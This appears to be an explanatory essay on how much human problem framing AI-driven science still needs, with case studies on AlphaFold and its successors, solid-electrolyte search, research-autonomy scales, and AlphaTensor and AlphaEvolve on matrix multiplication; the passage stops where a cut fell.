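# How far AI can automate scientific discovery, and who frames each new kind of problem

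## What it means to frame a scientific problem for a machine

Computer programs have taken part in scientific research since the 1960s, when the DENDRAL project at Stanford University set out to infer the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. It combined a search procedure with rules that encoded chemists' knowledge. Most of today's systems instead learn from data and work on a much larger scale. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins from their amino acid sequences. Other systems have generated millions of candidate crystals, and one has proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease.

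In nearly all of this work, people did a great deal before the machine started. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) points out that a predictive model like AlphaFold generally starts from a problem defined by humans, a fixed representation of inputs and outputs, data selected by humans and an external measure of success. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) says much the same of the crystal and drug results. This preparatory work is called problem framing. It turns a scientific question into a task a machine can work on by settling the question, the form of an answer, the data and the test of success. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) calls solving a ready-made problem the "easy" part of science and coming up with one the "hard" part.

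From observations like these comes a broader claim. AI tools solve problems that people have framed, little carries over to the next kind of problem, and so people must start again each time. If that is true and stays true, faster solving will never by itself take people out of research. But the claim runs together three different things:

1. People choose the question. Out of everything unknown, somebody decides that this is worth the effort.
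2. People build the task. They fix what counts as an answer, collect the data and set up the test.
3. The system must be retrained, because what it learned for the last kind of problem does not serve for the next.

A case can confirm one of these and refute another. To see how, a reader needs some vocabulary.

### Models, training and agents

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the simplest version, engineers show the model examples with known answers, measure its error, and repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce it. Reinforcement learning can work without known answers. The model makes an attempt, a scoring procedure returns a reward, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a scientist, the practical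 difference is that training on examples requires a stock of solved cases, while reinforcement learning requires a score that a machine can obtain many thousands of times without taking too much time or money.

An evaluator is anything that scores or checks a proposed answer. It may be a program, a laboratory measurement, or a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. An evaluator can supply the reward during training, or it can steer a search or check a finished answer without changing the model's parameters.

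Retraining means changing those parameters with new data or new practice so that the model can handle a new problem. It matters most for specialised models, which do one job. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and take on many kinds of task without retraining for each, because the user can describe the task in words. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can act over many steps.

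The software around the model is called the scaffold, though some engineers call it a harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, divides an agent into the language model, a fixed prompt that frames the task, code that handles the model's requests for tools, code that extracts an answer in the required format, and a grader that computes the reward. Much of the framing is in the prompt, the answer format and the grader. Someone can rewrite all three to give the agent a new problem without changing the model's parameters.

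*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for people working in mathematics and machine learning, describes how this works in practice. The researcher brings an idea, or just a well-posed question, and outlines goals, metrics, constraints, approaches already tried and promising directions. The agent then draws up a detailed plan, writes code, runs experiments, records and analyses the results, and repeats, for hours or days. In this arrangement the first claim holds and the third fails. The second is harder to judge. A person did build part of the task, but setting up a project takes a couple of minutes, while assembling data can take years, and it would be misleading to say only that "people framed the problem" in both cases. Thin framing also has a drawback, as the guide warns that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

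The phrase "little carries over" depends on two more terms, problem class and transfer. A problem class is a group of problems that share one framing, so that a system set up for one can attempt the others without new human setup. Predicting the shape of a second protein is in the same class as predicting the first, but designing a crystal is not. Transfer is better performance on a new problem because of what was learned or built for an earlier one. Improvement from a reused database or piece of laboratory software therefore counts, even if the model itself starts from nothing. A system's success on millions of problems in one class doesn't show whether anything will transfer to the next class.

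### From a better electrolyte to a machine task

A battery's electrolyte is the material through which ions (charged atoms) travel between the two electrodes, the anode and the cathode. In common lithium-ion batteries it is a flammable liquid. A solid electrolyte could be safer and work with electrodes that store more energy. *2026 roadmap on next-generation solid electrolytes for battery applications* (Strauss, Brezesinski and colleagues, 2026) surveys the candidates, and Bisht and colleagues use the search for solid electrolytes as their running example.

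A machine cannot search for "a better solid electrolyte" until someone specifies what "better" means. The obvious choice is ionic conductivity, a measure of how readily ions move through the material. It is a single number that researchers can estimate by computation. Sulfides do very well on that measure, with several exceeding 10 millisiemens per centimetre and one reaching 32. But they tend to decompose against high-voltage cathodes and lithium anodes, and they can give off toxic hydrogen sulfide on contact with moist air. Halides, which are compounds of chlorine and related elements, are much more stable next to a high-voltage cathode but break down against the anode. Ranking materials by stability at the cathode therefore gives a different list from ranking them by conductivity.

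Ranking the materials by ease of manufacture changes the order again. Battery-grade lithium sulfide, an ingredient of many sulfide electrolytes, remains expensive, and Strauss and colleagues doubt whether production of some materials that laboratories now make by milling can be scaled up at all. Searching for one best material may even be a mistake, because some designs use a halide on the cathode side and a sulfide layer between it and the anode, and so need a compatible pair.

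MatterGen, for example, generates candidate inorganic materials aimed at whichever property its user names, but it does not choose the property. Bisht and colleagues leave that choice to scientists in the field, who must judge which bottleneck is currently the worst and consider what equipment they have for checking the candidates.

The next step is to choose the set of candidates. One group evaluated about 12,000 materials with machine learning and physical calculations, and reported that this raised the likelihood of finding fast conductors 2.7 times. Another screened 740,000. A larger set does not help if the selection rule excludes the good materials. Models often assume an idealised recipe, while real sulfides allow many substitutions. One compound found in a screen of 3,800 conducted only modestly until its discoverers swapped in some strontium. Screens also tend to favour materials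 that theory predicts to be stable. A strict stability filter would exclude many of the best conductors, including a lithium silicon sulfide iodide that Strauss and colleagues single out, because they are metastable, meaning that they persist although a more stable arrangement of the same atoms exists.

Then somebody has to choose the data. In a 2020 comparison, laboratories measured the conductivity of identical samples of sulfide powder, and their results had a standard deviation of more than 50 per cent. The pressure on the sample, its storage history and the method of analysis may all have contributed. A model trained on published conductivities learns this scatter along with the chemistry, unless a person decides which measurements to trust or pays for new ones under fixed conditions.

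The last choice is how to test the candidates. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. An attempt at synthesis can take months, and its result needs interpretation before it counts as evidence. Calculation therefore allows far more candidates to be tested, but it reveals less about whether a material would work in a battery. Real experiments can also be part of the search. One group used measurements to choose what to try next and arrived at a material with a conductivity of 13.02 millisiemens per centimetre. That is a good conductivity, but it doesn't establish how the material would behave against an anode.

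These four choices define a task. One example is to rank the lithium sulfides in a given database by predicted conductivity, using a model trained on measurements made at one pressure, and synthesise the top twenty. Changing any one of the choices may change which material comes out best.

The example shows what framing consists of, but it is weaker as evidence that all science works this way. Bisht and colleagues, who argue that current agents cannot do autonomous natural science, chose a problem whose answers are about as hard to check as any in science. They exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof assistant accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds.

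### Five entries for each case

Cases as different as a protein predictor and a chatbot that proves theorems are hard to compare without a common record. Five entries cover what matters for the three claims:

- **The question.** Who supplied it, and how specific was it when the machine received it?
- **The form of the answer.** A crystal structure, a proof, a program, a ranked list of drugs: who decided that this was what the system should produce?
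- **The data or training.** What did people collect, and did anyone change the model's parameters for this problem?
- **The evaluator.** Who devised the procedure that scored or checked the answers?
- **The judgement that the result mattered.** Who decided that a correct answer was also worth having?

The first entry relates to the claim about choosing questions. The form of the answer, the data and the evaluator show how much of the task people built, and the part of the third entry about training shows whether the system needed retraining. Credit for each part goes to whoever created it, so an evaluator that a person wrote is a human contribution even if a computer runs it a billion times.

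The judgement entry belongs to none of the three claims, and it is easy to confuse with the evaluator. GNoME, a system that searched for new crystals, shows why the two need separate entries. It predicted 2.2 million structures, using a computable criterion of stability as its evaluator. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, later assessed the proposals for novelty, practical use, and whether anyone could make them with current technology. According to Bisht and colleagues, the overwhelming majority failed on at least one of these counts. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures when GNoME was published, but this is not a success rate, because the number synthesised depends partly on time and laboratory capacity. The assessment of novelty and use is more informative, because a stability test cannot settle either question.

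### Automated steps and automated research

In fully automated research, machines choose the problem, frame it, carry out the work and judge the result. Automating only some of these steps is much easier, and announcements do not always distinguish between the two.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone still has to define those tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own use of agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every category of research activity between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text that the agents produced. This is weaker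 evidence that people do the planning than it looks, since a decision about what to work on takes few words whoever makes it. The better evidence is OpenAI's explicit statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Several authors have drawn up scales of autonomy to make such distinctions. King uses six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a system runs a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment decide the next without a person in between, but people set the question and the range of experiments. At Level 4, it can pose subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people choose. It identifies important problems and creates new concepts for itself only at Level 5. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an openly released model for mathematics and search, puts its top boundary in nearly the same place, where a system stops working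 within human objectives and starts forming its own. The levels assigned to different tasks in the model's development workflow ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5, with more room for autonomy in operational work than in design.

The scales, however, can rate the same system differently. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that goes from an idea in machine learning to a written paper, at Level 4, the top of a scale that starts at 0. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also uses a scale from 0 to 4 but puts the system at Level 2. Both ratings are correct because the scales use different criteria. The first gives its top level to any system that feeds its results back into its next step, while the second considers who has the authority to verify and accept the findings, which in this case is still people. A level is therefore nearly uninformative unless the reader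 knows which scale it comes from. *Autonomous Research Agents* also cautions that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgement.

As of August 2026, King knew of no system with the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and he found that existing systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. His levels measure how much people intervene, not the merit of the results, so a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong work.

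## AlphaFold: one problem prepared over decades

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function in a cell depends largely on that shape. By 1973, King recounts, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen had established that, under the right conditions, the amino acid sequence contains the information needed to produce the shape. This made it reasonable to look for a way to predict the shape from the sequence. Biologists looked for one for about fifty years, and in doing so did most of the framing that AlphaFold later relied on.

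### The archive and the contest

AlphaFold takes a string of letters, one for each amino acid in a protein, and outputs coordinates for each atom heavier than hydrogen. The problem is easy to state, but collecting enough solved examples to learn from took decades. Kohli (2026), the head of Google DeepMind's science programme, writes in the essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that working out a single structure in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Experimenters deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) put the number of different proteins with known structures at around 100,000 when they described AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. If Kohli's cost is typical, repeating that work would cost tens of billions of dollars.

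The field also had an evaluator, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years since 1994, its organisers have given teams the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. The teams submit predictions, laboratories determine the real structures, and independent assessors compare the two. No model can have trained on the answers, a guarantee that many AI benchmarks lack.

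*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how accuracy in the contest rose slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, while difficult proteins still couldn't be predicted well. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018, but Kohli says it was still too inaccurate to be scientifically useful. The team then redesigned it, and at the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate beyond the contest's 87 test items. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains whose structures laboratories had solved after the training data ended, and which had no close relative in that data.

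### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins from other organisms. Standard software lines these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein per row and corresponding positions in the same column. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, so columns that vary together suggest positions that are close in space. The program can also use the known structures of a few related proteins.

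Some of these databases were built for this purpose, including the Big Fantastic Database, which groups 2.2 billion sequences into about 66 million families. When Jumper and colleagues left out both this database and another collection of sequences from environmental samples, AlphaFold's average score on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100.

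Next comes the largest part of the network, the Evoformer. It keeps two tables, the alignment and a second one with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, and it refines them through 48 successive blocks. In each block, information passes from the alignment to the pairs and back again. The designers also built in some geometry. For any three positions A, B and C in a real object, the distances must satisfy

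d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C).

If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The Evoformer therefore revises its entry for each pair using the other two pairs in every triangle that contains it. The entries can still violate this rule, but the design makes consistent answers easier to learn.

The structure module then turns the pair table into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid body, and all of them start at the same point, facing the same way. The network moves and turns them in steps. It can break the links between neighbours in the chain at this stage, because keeping the chain intact would make it hard to adjust one part without disturbing the rest. The result goes back through the whole network several times, and a conventional physics program then repairs any impossible bonds.

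AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the local distances in the prediction will match an experiment. Across 10,795 protein chains, the score's correlation with actual accuracy was 0.76, so users can tell fairly well which parts of a structure to rely on.

DeepMind trained the network to predict the structures in the archive and to fill in hidden parts of the alignments. DeepMind then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of these predictions and the experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably without any new experiments. One training run took about eleven days on 128 specialised processor cores. Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

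### Choosing a "root node" problem

Kohli's essay describes how Google DeepMind selects its scientific targets. The company looks for "root node" problems, his term for bottlenecks whose removal would make many later discoveries possible. From these he picks the ones that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve within a decade. Protein folding also had the features he considers right for AI: a vast number of possible answers, a measurable goal and plenty of training data.

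All of this happened before there was a model to train, and the judgements concern the state of biology and the opinions of biologists. The account is good evidence that people chose the question, but much weaker evidence that people *have to* choose it, since nobody tried having a machine do so. It is also retrospective and comes from someone who runs the programme. And if a laboratory prefers problems with plentiful data and a clear score, its successes will tend to be weak evidence about problems without them.

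A sceptic might object that AlphaFold adds no new knowledge, because it only extends what experimenters had found. King notes that it does not explicitly derive a structure from a compact theory of folding, and I doubt a table of coordinates would satisfy a biologist who wanted such a theory.

AlphaFold has nevertheless supplied a great many facts. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report that, after decades of experiments, known structures covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. They used AlphaFold to extend that coverage to almost all human proteins. AlphaFold has predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, roughly 2,000 for every protein in the archive that Jumper and colleagues described. One framing of the problem served for all of them, so the work of preparing it was very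 small per protein. The predictions are not measurements, and those with low confidence may be worth little, but most of these proteins previously had no structure to consult.

The five entries for AlphaFold 2 are as follows:

- **The question.** Biologists posed it decades earlier, and DeepMind chose to work on it. It was completely specified by the time the machine received it.
- **The form of the answer.** People settled on atomic coordinates, the form in which the archive already stored structures. DeepMind added the confidence score.
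- **The data or training.** Experimenters supplied the structures, and others collected the sequences. DeepMind trained a new network for this one problem.
- **The evaluator.** DeepMind wrote the error measure for training. The CASP organisers and the laboratories that solved the test proteins provided the independent check.
- **The judgement that the result mattered.** Biologists had made it long before there was a result. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared with David Baker, confirmed it.

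### What the successors kept

AlphaFold 2 handled single proteins, but many proteins work in groups. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) recall in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that, soon after AlphaFold 2's release, researchers found that simple changes to the input were enough for surprisingly accurate predictions of how two proteins fit together. So some of the model's ability carried over to a related problem before anyone retrained it.

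AlphaFold-Multimer did better by training the AlphaFold 2 system specifically on interactions. It reused the general design and the archive, but its parameters were new. The input changed too, because the alignment now also had to connect different chains. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the alignment does this by putting proteins from the same species in the same row.

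AlphaFold 3 (2024) added DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, which required a deeper redesign. The old structure module moved rigid bodies shaped like amino acids, which does not work for a drug molecule. The team replaced it with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step, so it can handle any kind of atom. They also cut alignment processing to four small blocks, but kept the overall plan and left the 48 blocks of pair processing largely unchanged.

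DeepMind then trained the new network partly on predictions from the older model, AlphaFold-Multimer. Diffusion models tend to invent tidy structure where a protein has none, whereas AlphaFold-Multimer usually predicted long loose loops in such regions. This training data greatly reduced the problem. Some abilities also began to decline during training while others were still improving, so the engineers changed how often each kind of example appeared. AlphaFold 3 outperformed strong specialised methods in all but one of the categories tested, and it was also better at ordinary protein complexes. People had considerably widened the class of problems, and one model could cover it.

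*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with a similar name to AlphaFold but a different task. AlphaGenome takes a million DNA letters and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements for human cells, such as how actively a cell reads each gene. Its purpose is to predict what a small change in the DNA would do. The training data came from public experiments on human and mouse cells. The design follows U-Net, a type of network first developed for medical images, with added layers for long-range effects. AlphaGenome most closely resembles earlier DNA models such as Enformer, whose development Avsec also led. Avsec and colleagues do not list an AlphaFold network among its parts.

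To build AlphaGenome, the team trained several networks on the experimental data and then trained a single "student" model to reproduce their predictions. The student model matched or beat the best outside models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of DNA changes. AlphaGenome has only fairly general things in common with AlphaFold: large public archives, similar kinds of network layer, the same type of processor and a few of the same people. It is better evidence than AlphaFold 3 for the claim that little carries over to a new kind of problem.

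### Where the framing causes failures

According to Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold was trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. That target makes sense for a protein with one stable shape, but many proteins move, and some have regions with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3 still sometimes predicts a definite structure for those regions, although it usually marks the prediction as very low confidence. Running it repeatedly with different random starting points does not reproduce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution.

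Cereblon, a human protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when it holds certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. Proteins that switch between two folds pose a similar problem. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 study that attributes AlphaFold's successes with these proteins to memorised structures.

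A predicted structure also does not show whether replacing one amino acid will cause a disease. DeepMind built a separate model for that question, AlphaMissense, which draws on AlphaFold and combines structural context with evidence of how well evolution has preserved each position. Similarly, AlphaFold 3 predicts where a drug sits on a protein but does not directly predict how strongly it binds, as *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) points out. In both cases, the problem as originally framed did not cover what people wanted to know, and somebody had to add another model or calculation.

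### Structure prediction in 2026

Recent progress has come more from data and scale than from reframing the problem. In May, the research organisation Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2 along with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. ESMFold2 builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and Biohub says ESMFold2 leads standard tests on interactions between proteins. The AlphaFold database has gained almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes. This required faster search software, new accuracy checks and a redesigned interface, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

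Structural data for drugs remain scarce. The Protein Data Bank now has more than 200,000 entries, but one researcher estimates that only about 10,000 show a protein with a drug-like molecule. Five pharmaceutical companies therefore let OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, train further on 20,167 of their confidential structures. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the model then made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test cases, up from about a third before. The work has not been peer-reviewed, but the gain is large given that the question and the form of the answer stayed the same.

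Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places at the CASP contest held in Rome in late 2026. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their answers.

General-purpose models have also begun to take over some of the preparation. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, GLM-5.3, choose and arrange the related sequences for AlphaFold 3. For each protein complex, the agent formed a hypothesis, wrote its own analysis code, submitted an alignment and read AlphaFold's confidence scores before trying again. It never saw the correct structure. On complexes of proteins from different species, the average score for the predicted contact surface rose from 0.465 to 0.612 on one benchmark and from 0.482 to 0.562 on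 another, where 1 is perfect. The agent could make up to 60 submissions per complex while the default had one, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts to choose from. People also built the environment, set the budget and decided what feedback the agent would get. Still, the agent adapted the input to each complex, which a specialist might otherwise have done, and neither model needed retraining.

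It is less clear whether a general-purpose model can replace AlphaFold. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, tested coding agents on predicting structures from sequences. According to a machine-written summary published with the paper, the agents were reasonably accurate when they could use sequence and structure databases, much less accurate without them, and had little ability to pick the best of their own attempts. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, mentions another benchmark on which such models beat the best automated methods from the early CASP contests. But the answers to those contests have been public for years, and Ouyang argues from his own tests that the models are recalling proteins from their training data. If so, they depend, as AlphaFold does, on the structures that experimenters spent decades collecting.

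## Matrix multiplication: the same problem set up for AlphaTensor and for AlphaEvolve

In 2022 Google DeepMind trained a specialised model, AlphaTensor, to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. In 2025 it gave the same problem to AlphaEvolve, which uses general-purpose language models to rewrite programs. Because the problem did not change, comparing the two setups gives a fairly direct idea of how much human preparation the newer system saved.

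### Why one multiplication fewer matters

A matrix is a table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices, A and B, combines a row of A with a column of B. For two-by-two matrices, the top left entry is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁.

The other three entries have the same form, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven:

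- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries of the product:

- c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆
- c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂
- c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆
- c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

For example, p₁ + p₂ is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave the right answer for c₁₂.

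Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four, so it is a poor choice for small tables of numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices, so one can cut a large matrix into four blocks and apply the seven formulas to the blocks. This saves time because multiplying large blocks takes much longer than adding them, and each of the seven block multiplications can use the same method again. A four-by-four product then takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

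A method that multiplies n-by-n matrices with R multiplications can be applied recursively to N-by-N matrices, and the number of multiplications then grows roughly as N to the power logₙR. The exponent is 3 for the ordinary method and about 2.81 for Strassen's. A four-by-four method with 48 multiplications would lower it to about 2.79. Going from 49 to 48 saves only 2 per cent of the multiplications at each level of recursion, but matrices with about a million rows allow ten levels, and the total saving is then about 19 per cent.

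A method that relies on swapping the order of a product can't be applied level after level. It works on a table of numbers, where xy equals yx, but not on a table of blocks, because the blocks are matrices and for matrices xy usually doesn't equal yx.

### A game built for one kind of problem

Mathematicians had long known how to turn finding such methods into a search problem. They record the rule for multiplying matrices in a tensor, here a three-dimensional grid of zeros and ones. The cell at (i, j, k) contains a 1 if the product of A's i-th entry and B's j-th entry contributes to the k-th entry of the result. For four-by-four matrices, the grid has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, and 64 of them contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method.

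Finding a faster method means writing this tensor, T, as a sum of fewer simple pieces:

T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

Here each u, v and w is a list of numbers, and cell (i, j, k) of a piece contains the i-th number in u times the j-th in v times the k-th in w. Each piece corresponds to one multiplication, in which a combination of A's entries, given by u, is multiplied by a combination of B's entries, given by v. The list w shows where the product belongs in the result. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's p₁ is the triple u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1), w = (0, 1, 0, 1). The smallest possible number of pieces, R, is therefore the smallest possible number of multiplications.

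Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this into a single-player game. The player starts with the grid T and, on each move, picks a triple (u, v, w) and subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the grid. The aim is to reach a grid of zeros. Each move loses one point, so the shortest decomposition gets the best score. A player who runs out of moves first loses further points, depending on what is left in the grid. If the grid reaches zero, the subtracted products add up to exactly T, so the resulting method is guaranteed to be correct.

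The game is much harder to search than a board game. For most matrix sizes of interest, a player has more than a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for those games. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more are needed to finish, and a tree search uses these suggestions to look ahead. According to Google DeepMind (2022), its researchers had to add a network design suited to the problem, a procedure for generating practice data and a way to exploit symmetries.

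Decomposing a tensor is hard, but adding up randomly chosen triples produces a tensor with a known decomposition. The team made 5 million such examples as practice data. Training on a mixture of these and the game itself worked substantially better than training on either alone. To exploit the symmetries, the team also rewrote each target in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. A solution in any of them converts back into a solution of the original, and it may be easier to find. Training took a week, with 1,600 copies of the player generating games.

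AlphaTensor's best-known result is for arithmetic modulo 2, in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. The result does not extend to ordinary numbers, because it relies on adding and subtracting being the same modulo 2. For ordinary numbers AlphaTensor did not improve on 49, though it found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to reach it. It did reduce the count for some other sizes, for instance from 80 to 76 for a four-by-five matrix times a five-by-five one.

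Some of what AlphaTensor learned transferred between problems. A single network handled all sizes up to five, and Fawzi and colleagues found that training on many sizes at once improved the results. They also added measured running time to the score, which produced methods tuned to a particular processor without any other change to the game. But the game covers only operations that this kind of tensor can describe, so packing circles into a square would have needed a new game and probably a new network.

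The researchers also had to decide in advance which numbers the triples could contain, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues call this a limitation, since good methods may need numbers outside the chosen set.

### From moves to programs

In 2023, DeepMind followed with FunSearch, which searched among programs instead of mathematical objects. A small language model wrote variations on a short Python function, and the software ran each one and kept those that scored well. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It also found better procedures for packing items into bins. It worked on 10 to 20 lines of code at a time, needed tests that finished within 20 minutes, and used millions of samples from the language model.

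*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It can use tests that run for hours, and it needs only thousands of samples from its language models. Those models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which quickly supplied many suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied fewer but better ones. Unlike FunSearch, which gained nothing from larger models, AlphaEvolve does better as its models improve.

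A user has to supply a program to start from and an evaluator that turns any new version into one or more scores. Written advice and background reading are optional. For matrix multiplication, the starting program was a standard numerical optimiser that adjusts the numbers in the triples until their sum is close to T. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. The software picks a program from its database, along with several others that did well, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and the instructions.
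2. A language model replies with proposed edits to the code.
3. The software makes the edits and runs the new program on a chosen set of matrix sizes, starting from several random points for each size.
4. The evaluator rounds the numbers in each answer to the nearest whole or half number, so that the decomposition is exact. It scores the program by the fewest multiplications achieved for each size, and by the share of random starts that got there.
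5. The program goes into the database with its scores, where it may become the parent of a later version.

The database is designed to keep a variety of programs as well as the best ones, since an unpromising version can lead to a good one. The program behind the main result was produced from its ancestor by 15 rounds of edits. These edits included adding random noise to help the optimiser explore and a penalty for values far from a whole or half number. The language models' parameters did not change during this process.

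### The 48-multiplication result and its predecessors

The evolved program found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve also lowered the best known count for 13 other sizes. For example, it cut the count from 66 to 63 for a three-by-four matrix times a four-by-seven one, and from 93 to 90 for a four-by-five matrix times a five-by-six one.

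The 48-multiplication method uses halves and the square root of −1. AlphaTensor was limited to small whole numbers, so it could not have produced the method in that form however long it trained. People, rather than AlphaEvolve, probably chose to use complex numbers, because the lines that AlphaEvolve replaced in the published edits already used them.

Google DeepMind (2025) presented the result as an improvement on Strassen's 1969 algorithm, the best previously known "in this setting". Methods that multiply four-by-four matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed outside that setting. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, points to a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman that needs only 46. Waksman's method requires xy to equal yx, so it fails on blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote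 and exclude them for this reason, which seems fair because saving a multiplication is mainly useful when the method is applied to blocks.

The claim to be first is less secure. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that an earlier paper had announced a similar result. They removed the complex numbers by looking for a transformation that turns the decomposition into another valid one with the same number of pieces but only fractions. The resulting method works wherever division by 2 is possible. They also reduced the number of additions, which AlphaEvolve's score did not count.

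Others have since refined the method. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), for example, presents a version with smaller numerical errors. None of this work has reduced the number of multiplications, and a University of Lille catalogue of such methods still lists 48 as the best known.

There is now a third setup of the problem, which gives the AI the least to work with. The research organisation Epoch AI includes the search for a 47-multiplication method in a collection of unsolved problems for AI, and thinks 48 is unlikely to be the true minimum. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives a prompt of about a page that defines the tensor, specifies the file format for an answer and requires exact numbers so that a program can check it. It supplies no game, training data or starting program.

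### Beyond matrices

A team that already had AlphaTensor was bound to find the second setup easier, because it had years of experience with the tensor formulation. A better test of AlphaEvolve is how much work it takes to set up an unrelated problem.

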